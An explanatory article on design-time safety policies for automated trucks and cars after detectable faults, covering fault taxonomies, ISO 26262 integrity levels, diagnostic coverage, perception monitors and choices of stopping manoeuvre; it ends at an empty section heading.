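# Safety policies that keep automated vehicles safe after detectable faults

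## What a safety policy adds to a vehicle's reference architecture

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Engineers usually derive an ADS from a reference architecture, a reusable template of the system's parts, their functions and the connections between them. A safety policy adds to that template a set of rules, fixed at design time, that specify what driving the vehicle may still do, or whether it must stop, once it has detected or predicted a fault. Researchers pursue the same aim under other names, such as degradation policy, safety supervisor and graceful degradation. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2025) assesses a method for the graceful degradation of decision and control in a parcel-delivery case study, in the laboratory and on a test field.

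### A truck loses its front radar

Suppose a truck with an empty cab is driving itself along a motorway at 80 km/h when its front radar fails. Its cameras still work, so it can see the road, but it judges the distance and closing speed to the vehicle ahead less accurately. It could continue at 80 km/h, slow down, leave at the next exit, pull onto the hard shoulder or stop in its lane. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that simply stopping can be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

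A reference architecture alone helps only partly when a radar fails. *A Functional Reference Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Behere and Törngren, 2016) presents an architecture refined over five years on prototype vehicles. It sorts the components into perception, decision and control, and manipulation of the vehicle platform, meaning the machinery that steers, brakes and propels. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017) describes perception in more detail. In its template, radar is one of several environment sensors. Software extracts features from the raw data, tracks objects over time and builds a scene model for the planning modules. The scene model also includes the vehicle's own health states and errors, which a self-monitoring module tracks, so the planner can receive information about the radar failure. But the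 template is independent of any particular vehicle, and whoever builds the planner must still decide how fast and how far a truck may drive without radar.

Early prototypes often lacked a safety policy. Taş, Kuhnt and colleagues (2016), in *Functional System Architectures towards Fully Automated Driving*, compared several well-known vehicles and found that Bertha, a car that completed a historic route in Germany, had no fallback mechanism for degraded operation. Two Italian vehicles, BRAiVE and Deeva, had no module for handling failures. Ulm University's car could keep combining data from its remaining sensors when one failed, but it had no system monitor and so could not set itself a new goal, such as leaving the road. The race car Shelley came closest to having a policy. A separate monitor, running on its own hardware and written in a different programming language, brought the car to a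 controlled stop along its path whenever it found an error. This single rule was enough because Shelley drove where there were no obstacles.

On a motorway the truck needs more rules. For example, one entry in its policy might require a truck that loses its front radar to keep to the right-hand lane, drive no faster than 60 km/h (an illustrative figure), avoid overtaking and leave at the next exit. If a front camera fails as well, the truck would have to stop on the hard shoulder. Engineers can debate each entry in advance, using data on braking distances and camera range. On the road, the truck only has to recognise the fault and apply the entry. The main driving software remains free to choose how to drive within the new limits. Engineers call this set of permitted speeds, positions and manoeuvres an operating envelope.

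### Where the idea came from

The explicit proposal to add safety policies to reference architectures comes from *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018), a thesis for the Swedish licentiate, a research degree below the doctorate. Mohan wrote it at KTH in Stockholm as part of ARCHER, a publicly funded project that KTH ran with the truck maker Scania. ARCHER aimed to develop a reference architecture for fully automated heavy vehicles that would assume no operator on board and suit series production, but Scania was starting from an existing family of trucks with drivers. The project's final report, *Architecture and Safety for Autonomous Heavy Vehicles* (Svahn, 2019), explains that conventional safety analysis relies on a human always being available as the last fallback when the system degrades, so a driverless truck needs new principles for degradation.

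In *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving*, Mohan, Törngren and Behere (2017) write that earlier reference architectures, including one by Behere and Törngren, concentrated on achieving automation and did not treat functional safety in detail.

Mohan came to the policies by way of a problem. While examining what faults in a truck's existing systems would do to automated driving, the Scania case studies turned up many important assumptions about judging risk at run time. To see what such judging involves, take the form that Törngren and colleagues, Mohan among them, later gave it. A driving situation is acceptable as long as

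$$\hat{R}(m, \Delta t) < R_{max}$$

where $m$ is what the vehicle has observed of its surroundings, $\Delta t$ is a reasonable time to react, $\hat{R}$ is the estimated risk over that time and $R_{max}$ is the highest risk the designers will accept. A truck that has just lost its radar would have to work out $\hat{R}$ from a poorer $m$. A design that relies on this calculation after a fault therefore relies on it when it is least trustworthy.

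Mohan responded by moving part of the judgement to design time. Policies constrain the vehicle's operating envelope when failures are detected or predicted, and a supervisory element, simpler than the driving software, keeps the vehicle inside it. The idea was a by-product of the thesis, which is mainly about a process for designing architectures around old components. The policies take up one paragraph of the concluding chapter, which refers to two patent applications for the details. Mohan left hard questions as future work, such as where in the vehicle the supervisory element should sit and how an envelope can ensure safety without making the truck unreliable.

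A vehicle must still estimate risk on the road even when its envelopes are fixed in advance. Törngren and colleagues hold that nobody can predefine every hazardous event, so both the main driving software and its supervisor must make these estimates while driving. A policy can narrow the range of situations in which the estimates have to be right. Fewer things can happen to the truck at 60 km/h in the right-hand lane, with no overtaking, than at 80 km/h with all lanes open.

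### Levels, channels and integrity

Whether a vehicle needs such a policy depends on who takes over when the ADS cannot continue. SAE International's standard scale runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation everywhere). At level 3, the ADS does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for, but a person on board must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the ADS drives within its ODD and is also its own fallback, so when a trip cannot or should not continue, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash. The truck with the empty cab is a level 4 vehicle. Policies also matter at level 3, because a person who has stopped watching the road cannot take over at once.

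Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a cracked solder joint in the radar. An error is the incorrect state that results, such as an empty list of vehicles ahead. A failure occurs when the system no longer delivers its service, for instance when the truck does not brake for a car it should have detected. The labels depend on where one draws the system boundary, so a failure of the radar is a fault within the truck.

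A channel is an independent path from sensing to commands for the brakes, steering and drive. Törngren and colleagues give the vehicle two channels. The nominal channel drives when nothing is wrong, and a simpler supervisor channel monitors it and can take over.

How carefully engineers must develop each part depends on its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a scale from A to D in the functional safety standard ISO 26262. They rate a hazardous event by the severity of the possible injuries, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how well the driver or others at risk could control the outcome. For an event in the highest classes of severity and exposure, good controllability gives ASIL B, moderate gives C and poor gives D. Removing the driver can therefore raise the same brake fault from B to D. Mohan concludes that old components will have to meet stricter requirements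 than they were designed for. An envelope can ease some of these requirements. If a monitor is responsible for detecting when the vehicle is about to leave its limits, engineers can develop the far more complicated nominal channel to a lower ASIL.

### Three ways to survive a fault

Policies differ in how much driving they let the vehicle do after a fault, and the usual labels for this, "fail-operational", "fail-degraded" and "fail-safe", have caused much confusion. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that authors used "fail-operational" both for systems that carry on as before and for systems that keep only enough function to stop. To resolve this, they proposed asking whether there is a fault, whether the system is still in a safe state (one that poses no unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its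 specified function, and whether it does so with at least its nominal performance.

In their notation, $f$ is a combination of faults present at the same time. The value $o(f)$ is 1 if the system is safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but no longer does its job, and −1 if it is unsafe. The performance available after the faults is $p_a(f)$, and $p_{nom}$ is the performance expected of a fault-free system.

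| Regime | Condition | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$ | Electronic steering with two motors: one drops out, and the other can supply all the torque required |
| Fail-degraded | $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$ | Limp-home mode of a combustion engine: the trip goes on at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | $o(f)=0$ | Safe Halt, an emergency function that takes an automated vehicle along a prepared path to a stop |
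| Fail-unsafe | $o(f)=-1$ | A vehicle that can neither drive on nor stop safely |

The steering example also shows that the answer depends on which level of the system one considers. A steering motor that goes limp after a fault is fail-safe, because it stops working without causing harm. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor is strong enough, and fail-degraded if it is not. Similarly, the truck's radar can fail silently and harmlessly, which degrades the truck's perception, and the policy determines whether the truck continues with less performance or stops.

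Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition need not be a safe state, which matters to anyone writing a policy. It is the condition a vehicle reaches because of the mechanisms its designers gave it, and the remaining risk may still be too high, as could be the case for a truck stopped in a live lane after dark. They also note that a regime applies to a particular combination of faults and not automatically to a whole system. One unhandled combination makes the label false for the system. Ten distinct faults already give 1,023 combinations, and the car industry commonly deals with this growth by assuming one fault at a time. A policy with one entry per fault makes the same assumption, unless it also has a catch-all entry for everything else. Stolte and colleagues question whether engineers can divide the faults of a real, complex vehicle into such distinct units at all.

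### What "detectable" leaves out

Every entry in a policy begins with a detection. A fault is detectable if some monitor in the vehicle can recognise it in time for a response to help. A monitor can easily notice that a radar has stopped sending data, but it may miss a radar that keeps sending plausible but wrong distances. If no monitor catches the fault, the truck continues at 80 km/h and is still allowed to use every lane.

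In Törngren and colleagues' model of how hazardous events arise, an undetected critical error puts the vehicle into a hazardous state with unknown consequences. The vehicle may then crash, detect the error late or recover by luck. A policy therefore protects only against errors that the monitors detect, however good its entries are.

Without a driver, fewer faults can be detected. In Mohan's example, software may immediately detect a short circuit in the infotainment system, but with nobody in the cab to smell smoke, only a well-placed sensor can detect that it has started a fire. Drivers also hear sirens, so Mohan expects automated trucks to need parts that no truck has had before, such as microphones that locate an emergency vehicle. For the faults that a truck can already recognise, Mohan used the diagnostic monitors of Scania's electronic braking system.

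### Four sources of danger

Faults cause only some of the hazardous events on a road. Törngren and colleagues distinguish four sources of such events, and a policy that waits for a fault signal handles some of them much better than others.

A safety policy is best suited to random hardware faults, because they give a monitor something definite to detect. In these faults, a component wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment, as the truck's radar did. In the two-channel design, the nominal channel checks itself and the supervisor also checks it from outside. The nominal channel detects a failed supervisor when the supervisor's regular "live" signal stops. Faults in the platform, such as a flat tyre, also come with a status report that a policy entry can refer to.

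Systematic faults are mistakes in the design or the software. A policy can deal with one when its effects trigger a monitor, for example when the truck departs from the path its planner chose. But every truck in the series has the same mistake, and both channels of one truck may share it. In a common-cause fault, one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. Törngren and colleagues assign neither channel to detect these faults at run time and rely entirely on careful work at design time.

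Performance limitations can make a vehicle perceive its surroundings poorly even when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may overlook a pedestrian in poor light while passing every self-test. A policy triggered by faults does not respond in such cases. ISO 26262 treats faults as independent of the traffic situation, but a performance limitation appears only in particular situations, so it tends to coincide with danger. Törngren and colleagues consider giving the supervisor simpler, more defensive perception, but they expect this to produce false alarms that create new hazards, and they leave the question open.

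Some limitations become detectable once engineers know about them. Mohan imagines testing that reveals a side camera is blinded by road spray 40% of the time in certain markets, which would invalidate any safety argument that relied on camera and radar together. With a monitor that recognises a blinded lens, the safety policy could cover this condition with an ordinary entry. Limitations that nobody has thought of remain difficult to handle.

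The remaining source of danger is other traffic. A careless driver can cut in and endanger the truck even when all its parts work and its sensors have a clear view. The nominal channel has to avoid the collision with its own safety manoeuvre, and the supervisor steps in only if that manoeuvre does not happen or goes wrong. No entry in the policy applies, because no fault has occurred. But careless drivers will also cut in after the truck has lost its radar, so engineers have to choose a reduced speed that allows for this with only the remaining sensors.

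## Listing the faults and how each is detected

A safety policy needs a list of faults that monitors can detect. Engineers can draw up this list in two ways, both of which KTH and Scania tried. One is to go through the monitors already in the vehicle's parts and pick out the failures that need a response from the whole vehicle. The other is to take each part in turn, suppose that it fails, and decide how the vehicle should then behave.

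### Starting from the monitors a truck already has

Scania's electronic braking system was a natural first subject because every automated truck needs brakes and the company expected to reuse the entire system. Scania buys the system from a supplier. The system's computer controls the friction brakes at each wheel, coordinates them with the truck's other ways of slowing down, and runs the anti-lock and stability functions. The system comes with a diagnostic specification that lists every monitor in the software, the conditions that trigger and clear each one, and how the system reacts. Manufacturers first wrote such lists to help workshops find the part to replace.

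*A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* examines more than 700 monitors in this specification, using ten questions about what changes when nobody is driving. Some questions concern parts that only a driver touches, such as the brake pedal. Others concern failures that a driver would notice from a sound or a jerk, checks that a driver makes before setting off, and failures that the braking system cannot handle on its own.

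The researchers first set aside monitors that report trouble elsewhere in the truck, such as a missing message from another computer, which left about 500. They then removed monitors that light only a yellow warning lamp, which left about 330. Finally, they dropped monitors of the brake pedal and of trailer faults that do not affect the tractor, and counted identical monitors on different wheels once, which left 60. About 20 of these were checks that the truck can already run at start-up. The other 40 or so detect failures that the braking system cannot handle itself, and each became a requirement on the automated driving software.

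The drop from 500 to 330 depends on a shortcut that the architects responsible for brakes and vehicle dynamics took because the braking expert was not available. Where they lacked detailed knowledge, they relied on the colour of the warning lamp. They took yellow to mean a failure that had not happened yet, which the truck could check for before accepting a trip. But the lamp colours were chosen for trucks with a driver, and a failure that an alert driver can manage may deserve only a yellow lamp and still be serious when the cab is empty. The method includes a question about whether drivers' ability to notice a failure influenced how critical its monitor was, and the braking expert would be the right person to answer it.

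One existing monitor depends on the driver's judgement. If the driver keeps pressing the brake pedal harder, the software infers that the brakes are delivering less than the system estimates. Without a driver, the automated driving software would have to estimate the truck's speed and position from its surroundings alone, and check that the truck slows down as much as requested.

The researchers also decided that the driving software mainly needs to know which function it has lost, and that the cause matters less. This keeps a policy short because many faults can share one entry, such as "service brakes unavailable".

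The fault list depends on the quality of the specification. Braking has long been critical to safety, so suppliers monitor it thoroughly. They may not have given headlights the same care, although a truck whose cameras need light at night depends on them.

### Starting from the parts

A list built from existing monitors omits any failure that nobody monitors. In *ATRIUM* (Mohan, Roos and colleagues, 2017), architects instead start by listing the vehicle's elements and the ways an element can fail. For every pair of element and failure mode, they write down the effect on the vehicle and assign a goal, meaning how the vehicle should behave after that failure. A pair together with its goal already has the form of a policy entry. If the existing design cannot achieve the goal, the architects propose one or more changes. They choose among the proposals at the end, because one change may solve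 several problems.

Architects often have to decide before they have the facts. In ATRIUM, they record each gap as a question for a specialist and adopt an assumption to keep working. If the specialist needs time, for instance to test how much traffic a network can carry, the question becomes a task with an agreed date. Unfinished tasks go into a list of risks that accompanies the design. The architects keep every assumption on record. If one turns out to be wrong, they mark it as invalid and re-examine every pair that relied on it.

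Scania applied the process to a level 3 function for motorways, with a single goal for all failures. The truck would gradually slow down and increase its distance from other vehicles while the driver still had time to take over, and it would stop in its lane if the driver did not respond. The architects examined about 25 elements and 80 pairs, and in nine cases the existing design could not achieve the goal. For example, if a gateway between two parts of the truck's network fails, the messages needed for a safe stop may not get through. The architects could add a second communication path or put a simple stopping function on each side.

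About 30% of the questions and tasks overturned an assumption and forced the architects to redo work, which is a good reason to keep the records. The evidence that ATRIUM finds more failures is weaker, because a control group that analysed the same function with traditional methods got comparable results, though with poorer documentation. However, Mohan reports that the thesis's methods exposed weaknesses that earlier, unsystematic work at Scania had missed.

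The architects considered three failure modes: an element stops working, loses power or loses communication. In all three the element stops sending data, so they do not cover a radar that keeps sending wrong distances. The study also left out simultaneous failures.

### What each kind of monitor can detect

*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) divides diagnosis into detection (whether there is a fault), isolation (where it is) and identification (its type and size). A policy usually needs more than detection. If it has separate entries for radar and camera faults, it needs isolation. An entry that sets a speed according to the remaining braking force also needs identification.

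*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) matches example faults to monitors in three layers. The lowest layer checks the sensors and driving functions, the middle layer checks the computers that run them, and the top layer, on a separate safety computer, checks the vehicle as a whole. The layers also check each other, so the lower two can fail without disaster and need less rigorous development. The selection below shows some of these matches.

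| Example fault | Monitor or other measure | Layer and integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor messages arrive irregularly | Message-rate check | Sensors and functions, low |
| Sensor misses an object or reports one that is not there | Fusion with other kinds of sensor, comparison with the safety channel, check of driving conditions | Sensors and functions, low |
| Planned path leads to a collision | Comparison with the safety channel | Sensors and functions, low |
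| Driving software crashes or hangs | Heartbeat with watchdog | Sensors and functions, low |
| Memory corruption in a main computer | Error-correcting codes, built-in self-test | Computers, medium |
| Arbitrary fault in the middle layer | Challenge-response with watchdog | Vehicle, high |
| Wrong wheel speed from an actuator | No monitor; high-integrity sensor design | Vehicle, high |

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals while it is running. A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm if the heartbeat does not arrive. Together they detect crashes, but a program can send heartbeats on time while producing wrong results.

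Challenge-response is a harder test, in which the monitor sends a question and the monitored part must compute the right answer in time. Fu and colleagues use it because it also covers memory and processor faults. But it tests only the circuits and code used to compute the answer, so a fault elsewhere in the same computer can go undetected.

A message-rate check detects sensor data that arrive late or not at all. The test equipment in *FaultGene* (2026) can delay sensor data and imitate a slightly misaligned sensor. A message-rate check would detect the delay but not the misalignment, because a misaligned sensor still sends its data on time.

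Error-correcting codes add extra bits to each word in memory. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. These codes do not detect a wrong value that the software computed and the memory stored correctly.

Plausibility checks compare a value with what is physically possible or with other recent values. They detect a radar reading of a car approaching at 900 km/h but may miss a reading of 60 m when the true distance is 40 m.

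Comparing a channel with a second one can detect this last kind of error, but it can't identify which of the two is wrong. Three channels allow a majority vote, but the vote can be wrong. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) examines a power-steering controller with three redundant sensors. The controller always detects a sensor that shuts down. A drifting sensor appears to work while its output is wrong, and once two sensors have drifted, they outvote the good one.

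Fu and colleagues list seven faults in the driving functions themselves. For five of them, the only monitor is a comparison with the safety channel. That channel uses fewer sensors and simpler algorithms than the nominal channel, so some disagreements between the two will come from the safety channel's limitations.

### False alarms, missed faults and the cost of waiting

Any monitor can miss a fault, which leaves the vehicle driving without restrictions while relying on wrong information. It can also raise a false alarm, which makes a fault-free vehicle slow down or stop, and sudden braking on a clear motorway is dangerous. A stricter threshold usually reduces missed faults but increases false alarms.

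Many faults are transient, meaning they disappear without repair. For example, the next write to memory erases a flipped bit, and road spray clears from a camera lens. A permanent fault, such as a cracked solder joint, remains until somebody repairs it. Stopping a truck for every transient fault would interrupt too many trips, so engineers use debouncing, in which the monitor confirms a fault only after it has persisted for a set time or number of checks.

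Suppose a healthy radar sends 20 frames per second, or 72,000 an hour, and fails its plausibility check once in 10,000 frames. A policy that reacted to every failed check would produce about seven false alarms an hour. If the monitor waits for three failed checks in a row, and the failures are independent, the rate falls to one false alarm in about 14 million hours. The true reduction is smaller because real disturbances are seldom independent. For example, spray that spoils one frame will probably spoil the next.

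Waiting for more frames before confirming a fault delays the response. Three frames take up to 0.15 seconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h travels 3.3 m, and ten frames take up to half a second, or 11 m. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) illustrates the possible effect of such delays with motorway simulations in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The debounce time and the vehicle's response must together fit into the time before a fault can cause harm. The driving software can recover some of this time by discarding suspect frames at once, without waiting for the monitor to confirm the fault.

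### How much coverage is enough

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's dangerous failures that its monitors detect. *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025) expresses it as the rate of detected failures divided by the total rate. The rate of dangerous failures that escape detection follows directly, as in *Functional safety* (2015):

$$\lambda_{DU} = (1 - DC) \times \lambda_D$$

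Here $\lambda_D$ is the rate of dangerous failures, $DC$ is the diagnostic coverage and $\lambda_{DU}$ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures. Suppose a part fails dangerously $10^{-5}$ times per hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and the rate of undetected dangerous failures must not exceed $10^{-8}$ per hour. The monitors can then miss at most $10^{-8}/10^{-5} = 0.001$ of the dangerous failures, so they must detect at least 99.9% of them.

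| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 90% | $10^{-6}$ |
| 99% | $10^{-7}$ |
| 99.9% | $10^{-8}$ |

The limit of $10^{-8}$ is the ISO 26262 target for ASIL D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives it as 10 failures in $10^9$ hours, compared with 100 for ASIL B and C. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives the same figure for ASIL D. In the example, 99% coverage would therefore meet the ASIL C target but miss the ASIL D target by a factor of ten.

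The calculation is only illustrative. The target applies to all the hardware whose failure could violate a given safety goal, so no single part may use up the whole allowance. If this part's share were one failure in $10^9$ hours, it would need 99.99% coverage. The calculation also assumes that every undetected failure violates the safety goal and that every detected failure is harmless, which requires the vehicle's response to work each time. ISO 26262 has a separate measure for latent faults, such as a failed monitor, which do no harm until a second fault occurs.

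High coverage is expensive to achieve and to demonstrate. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) cites 99% as a typical requirement for one class of fault in chip manufacturing tests, and notes that costs rise rapidly as the requirement increases. Engineers estimate coverage by injecting faults and counting how many the monitors detect. Showing 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 randomly chosen faults with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault injected. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that diagnostic coverage often decides whether a design complies with its ASIL, and that working through every possible fault is prohibitively expensive for complex automotive chips.

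Studies of what a vehicle should do after a fault often assume that the fault has been detected. Fu and colleagues prove their switching logic correct under the assumption that every fault is permanent and detected, and Lodder and colleagues assume that faults are detected and classified before their controller receives them.

### Faults in learned perception

Coverage is hardest to establish for the neural networks that detect vehicles and people in sensor data. When such a network misses a cyclist, the cause is often a performance limitation, which has no known failure rate per hour. Engineers also cannot list every scene in which the network will go wrong.

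*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trains a monitor on the internal signals of a network that detects objects with lidar, a laser scanner. The monitor estimates whether the network has missed a road user in a corridor extending 50 m ahead. In the test data, the network missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 frames. When set to catch 95% of these frames, the monitor raised false alarms on 75.9% of the frames without a miss, so fewer than one alarm in five was genuine. When set to catch half of the frames with a miss, it still raised false alarms on 23.9% of the frames without one. At 99%, every version of the monitor raised false alarms on at least 92% of the frames without a miss.

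These figures make the monitor look somewhat worse than it would be on the road, because the test counts a badly placed detection as a miss, and a miss in a single frame need not be dangerous. Using several frames in sequence helped, since a comparable single-frame monitor had a false alarm rate of 81.8% at the 95% setting. Even so, a policy that sent the truck to the hard shoulder on such a signal would be unusable. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as sufficient assurance on its own.

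A network's internal signals can also appear normal while it fails. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore adds information from a separate, general-purpose model to predict missed people.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use a monitor to check a network's output against an explicit rule. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They simulated 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of them without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor detected 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%, and Yang and Wang calculate that up to 3.6% of ordinary runs could produce a false alarm.

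The monitor missed two failures because no rule covered them. In both, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. In a run with strong glare, the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking vanished for 12 frames. If the network had never detected the pedestrian, the monitor would have had nothing to track.

Limits derived from data can fail in a similar way. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses error bounds built from recorded data to correct a network's output while the vehicle drives. In simulation, 45 of 54 scenarios ended unsafely with the network alone, and the correction made 33 of those safe. In the 12 that stayed unsafe, the network's errors fell outside the bounds.

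A monitor that compares two networks does not need to predict their errors. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, comparing a camera network with a lidar network. When they placed a box with a picture of a car in the vehicle's path, the camera network identified a truck and the lidar network identified no vehicle. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers demonstrated the monitor but did not measure how often it missed faults or raised false alarms.

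To avoid needless alarms, Aslam and colleagues compare the networks' outputs only for objects inside a zone around the vehicle that grows with its speed. This delays some warnings, because a difference over a distant object doesn't count until the object enters the zone, when the vehicle has less room to respond.

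## Choosing how and where the vehicle stops

Once a monitor has confirmed a fault, the policy entry must specify a manoeuvre. The truck on the motorway has five broad options. It can drive on to a workshop under tighter limits, leave at the next exit, pull onto the hard shoulder, stop in its lane, or brake with no view of the road (blind braking). Driving to a workshop takes longest and needs the most working parts. Blind braking needs almost none, but the truck stops wherever it happens to be.

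### What must still work

| Option | Sensing | Steering | Braking | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on to a workshop | All directions, with enough range for the reduced speed | Full, with a backup | Full, with a backup | A planner for ordinary traffic and a fallback for the next fault |
| Leave at the next exit | All directions, including cross traffic at the end of the slip road | Full | Nearly full | The same, for a few minutes |
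| Pull onto the shoulder | Ahead, plus alongside and behind on the shoulder side | Enough for a lane change | Adjustable | A planner, or a path stored before the fault |
| Stop in lane | Ahead, plus the vehicle's position in its lane | Enough to follow the lane | Adjustable | A simple controller |
| Brake blindly | None after the fault | Held at the last angle | Stored pressure | None after the fault |

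ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) begins to classify stopping manoeuvres. It covers stopping in a straight line and stopping in lane, and gives basic principles for choosing a manoeuvre. Continuing to a workshop is a degraded mode, so it needs its own limits and a further fallback.

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) describes blind braking for a vehicle that has lost all its electronics. A tank stores hydraulic pressure, and while the electronics work, the vehicle's computers keep adjusting a valve that determines how hard this pressure would brake the vehicle if they all failed at that moment. When a watchdog stops receiving the electronics' heartbeat signal, the pressure reaches the brakes at the last valve setting, and a moderate force holds the steering wheel at its current angle. Researchers in Karlsruhe built a prototype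 of the hydraulics into a Volkswagen Golf.

In Duerr and colleagues' reference values, the planner picks a new braking rate four times a second, between 1 and 9 m/s². It cannot know when in the next quarter of a second a failure might come, so it minimises the average penalty over all the possible moments. Leaving out the short time the valve takes to move, which their full method includes, the chosen rate is

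$$a^* = \arg\min_a \frac{1}{\Delta t}\int_0^{\Delta t} P(v_0, t_{fail}, a)\, dt_{fail}$$

where $v_0$ is the current speed, $t_{fail}$ is the moment of failure, $\Delta t$ is the quarter-second interval and $P$ is the penalty for the resulting stop. The penalty rises if the vehicle would cross the predicted position of another road user or come to rest on railway tracks. In their main example, the vehicle must brake gently enough for the car behind to avoid hitting it, but hard enough to stop before it enters a road ahead.

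At 80 km/h the truck covers 5.6 m in a quarter of a second, so the stopping point is uncertain by about that much even if the planner knows the speed and road grip exactly. After the failure the truck cannot react to anything new. With the steering held still it follows a circular arc, which works on a straight road or a steady bend, but a truck that failed just before a bend would leave its lane. A computer that sent wrong commands but kept sending its heartbeat would not trigger the stop.

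After a fault, a vehicle that still has power, steering and brakes can continue to a planned stopping place. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) presents a fallback for vehicles in the German research project UNICARagil. The main planner regularly supplies an emergency path with a maximum speed for each point along it. If the main sensors or the planner fail, Safe Halt follows the latest path to its end, using its own separate sensors to check for obstacles and adjust the speed. In one test run, the vehicle stopped for objects in its path, then continued to the planned stopping place after the testers removed them.

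Separate sensors matter because most of the other emergency systems that Ackermann reviewed use the vehicle's main sensors or assume the worst about how other road users will move. If the main sensors fail, a vehicle with one of those systems can stop quickly, but driving farther to a better place becomes riskier with every second. Safe Halt met its specified requirements in Ackermann's tests, though Ackermann recommends validating it in public traffic. Safe Halt only supplies a path, so it can't help when the steering, brakes or electrical supply fail. A truck that had to survive those failures too would need something like the stored brake pressure as a last resort.

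Lodder and colleagues simulated a car pulling over from a line of three onto the road shoulder. The car could start braking while still in its lane or wait until it had left the lane.

| Where braking begins | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Time for the following car to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 8.2 s | 118 m | 13.9 s |
| After leaving the lane | 10.8 s | 191 m | 7.6 s |

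They recommend leaving the lane first where the surroundings allow it, because this disturbs the following traffic less and puts smaller sideways loads on the car. But leaving the lane first requires 73 m more road and keeps the faulty car moving for another 2.6 seconds. For a truck whose brakes are weakening, the extra time could matter more than the disturbance to the vehicle behind.

This comparison used a car with working steering. In separate runs, Lodder and colleagues simulated a power steering failure by halving the effect of every steering command. The controller still brought the car to the shoulder, and it steered more smoothly when it accounted for the failure and could command twice the angle. This is a practical reason to identify a fault's size as well as its location. The simulated road was straight, and the simulated car followed essentially the same equations that the controller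 used to predict its motion, so a real car would match those predictions less closely.

### Where a stop is dangerous

A truck that stops in the left lane of a motorway has fast traffic coming up behind it and may be several lanes from the shoulder. If a radar fails there but the side and rear sensors still work, the truck should change lanes before it slows down much, because merging gets harder as the speed difference grows. If those sensors don't work either, changing lanes could be worse than stopping in lane with the hazard lights on. The policy therefore needs different responses to the same radar failure, depending on which other sensors still work.

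A tunnel may have no shoulder, and a stationary vehicle can block the route for rescuers. A truck that can still detect what is ahead and brake should usually drive out slowly. An overheating brake or battery makes getting out more urgent, but the truck may lose the ability to move before it reaches the exit, so the policy's choice has to depend on how long the remaining parts will last.

A vehicle that stops immediately at a junction may block cross traffic, including ambulances. Stopping on a level crossing is more dangerous, because a train can't swerve and needs a long distance to stop, so a truck that can still move should clear the tracks first. The best protection is a rule, followed before any fault occurs, that the truck must not enter a junction or crossing unless there is room for it on the far side. This rule doesn't help a truck whose drive fails on the tracks, but it keeps trucks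 from waiting there for a queue to move.

Ackermann draws general conditions for a stopping place from a 2015 paper by Reschka and Maurer. On fast roads, the vehicle should stop outside the flow of traffic. It should not block other road users, especially emergency vehicles, and approaching drivers must be able to see it from far enough away. A designer can store suitable places in the map, but a parked van or a snowdrift may occupy the chosen place when the vehicle needs it.

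Road builders can also help by providing places to stop. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (2026) considers hard shoulders, emergency refuge lanes and "safe harbours". The policy then has to account for how far apart these places are. A truck that can travel only one more kilometre needs a refuge within that distance, or it must be ready to stop in its lane.

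### Two cases from San Francisco

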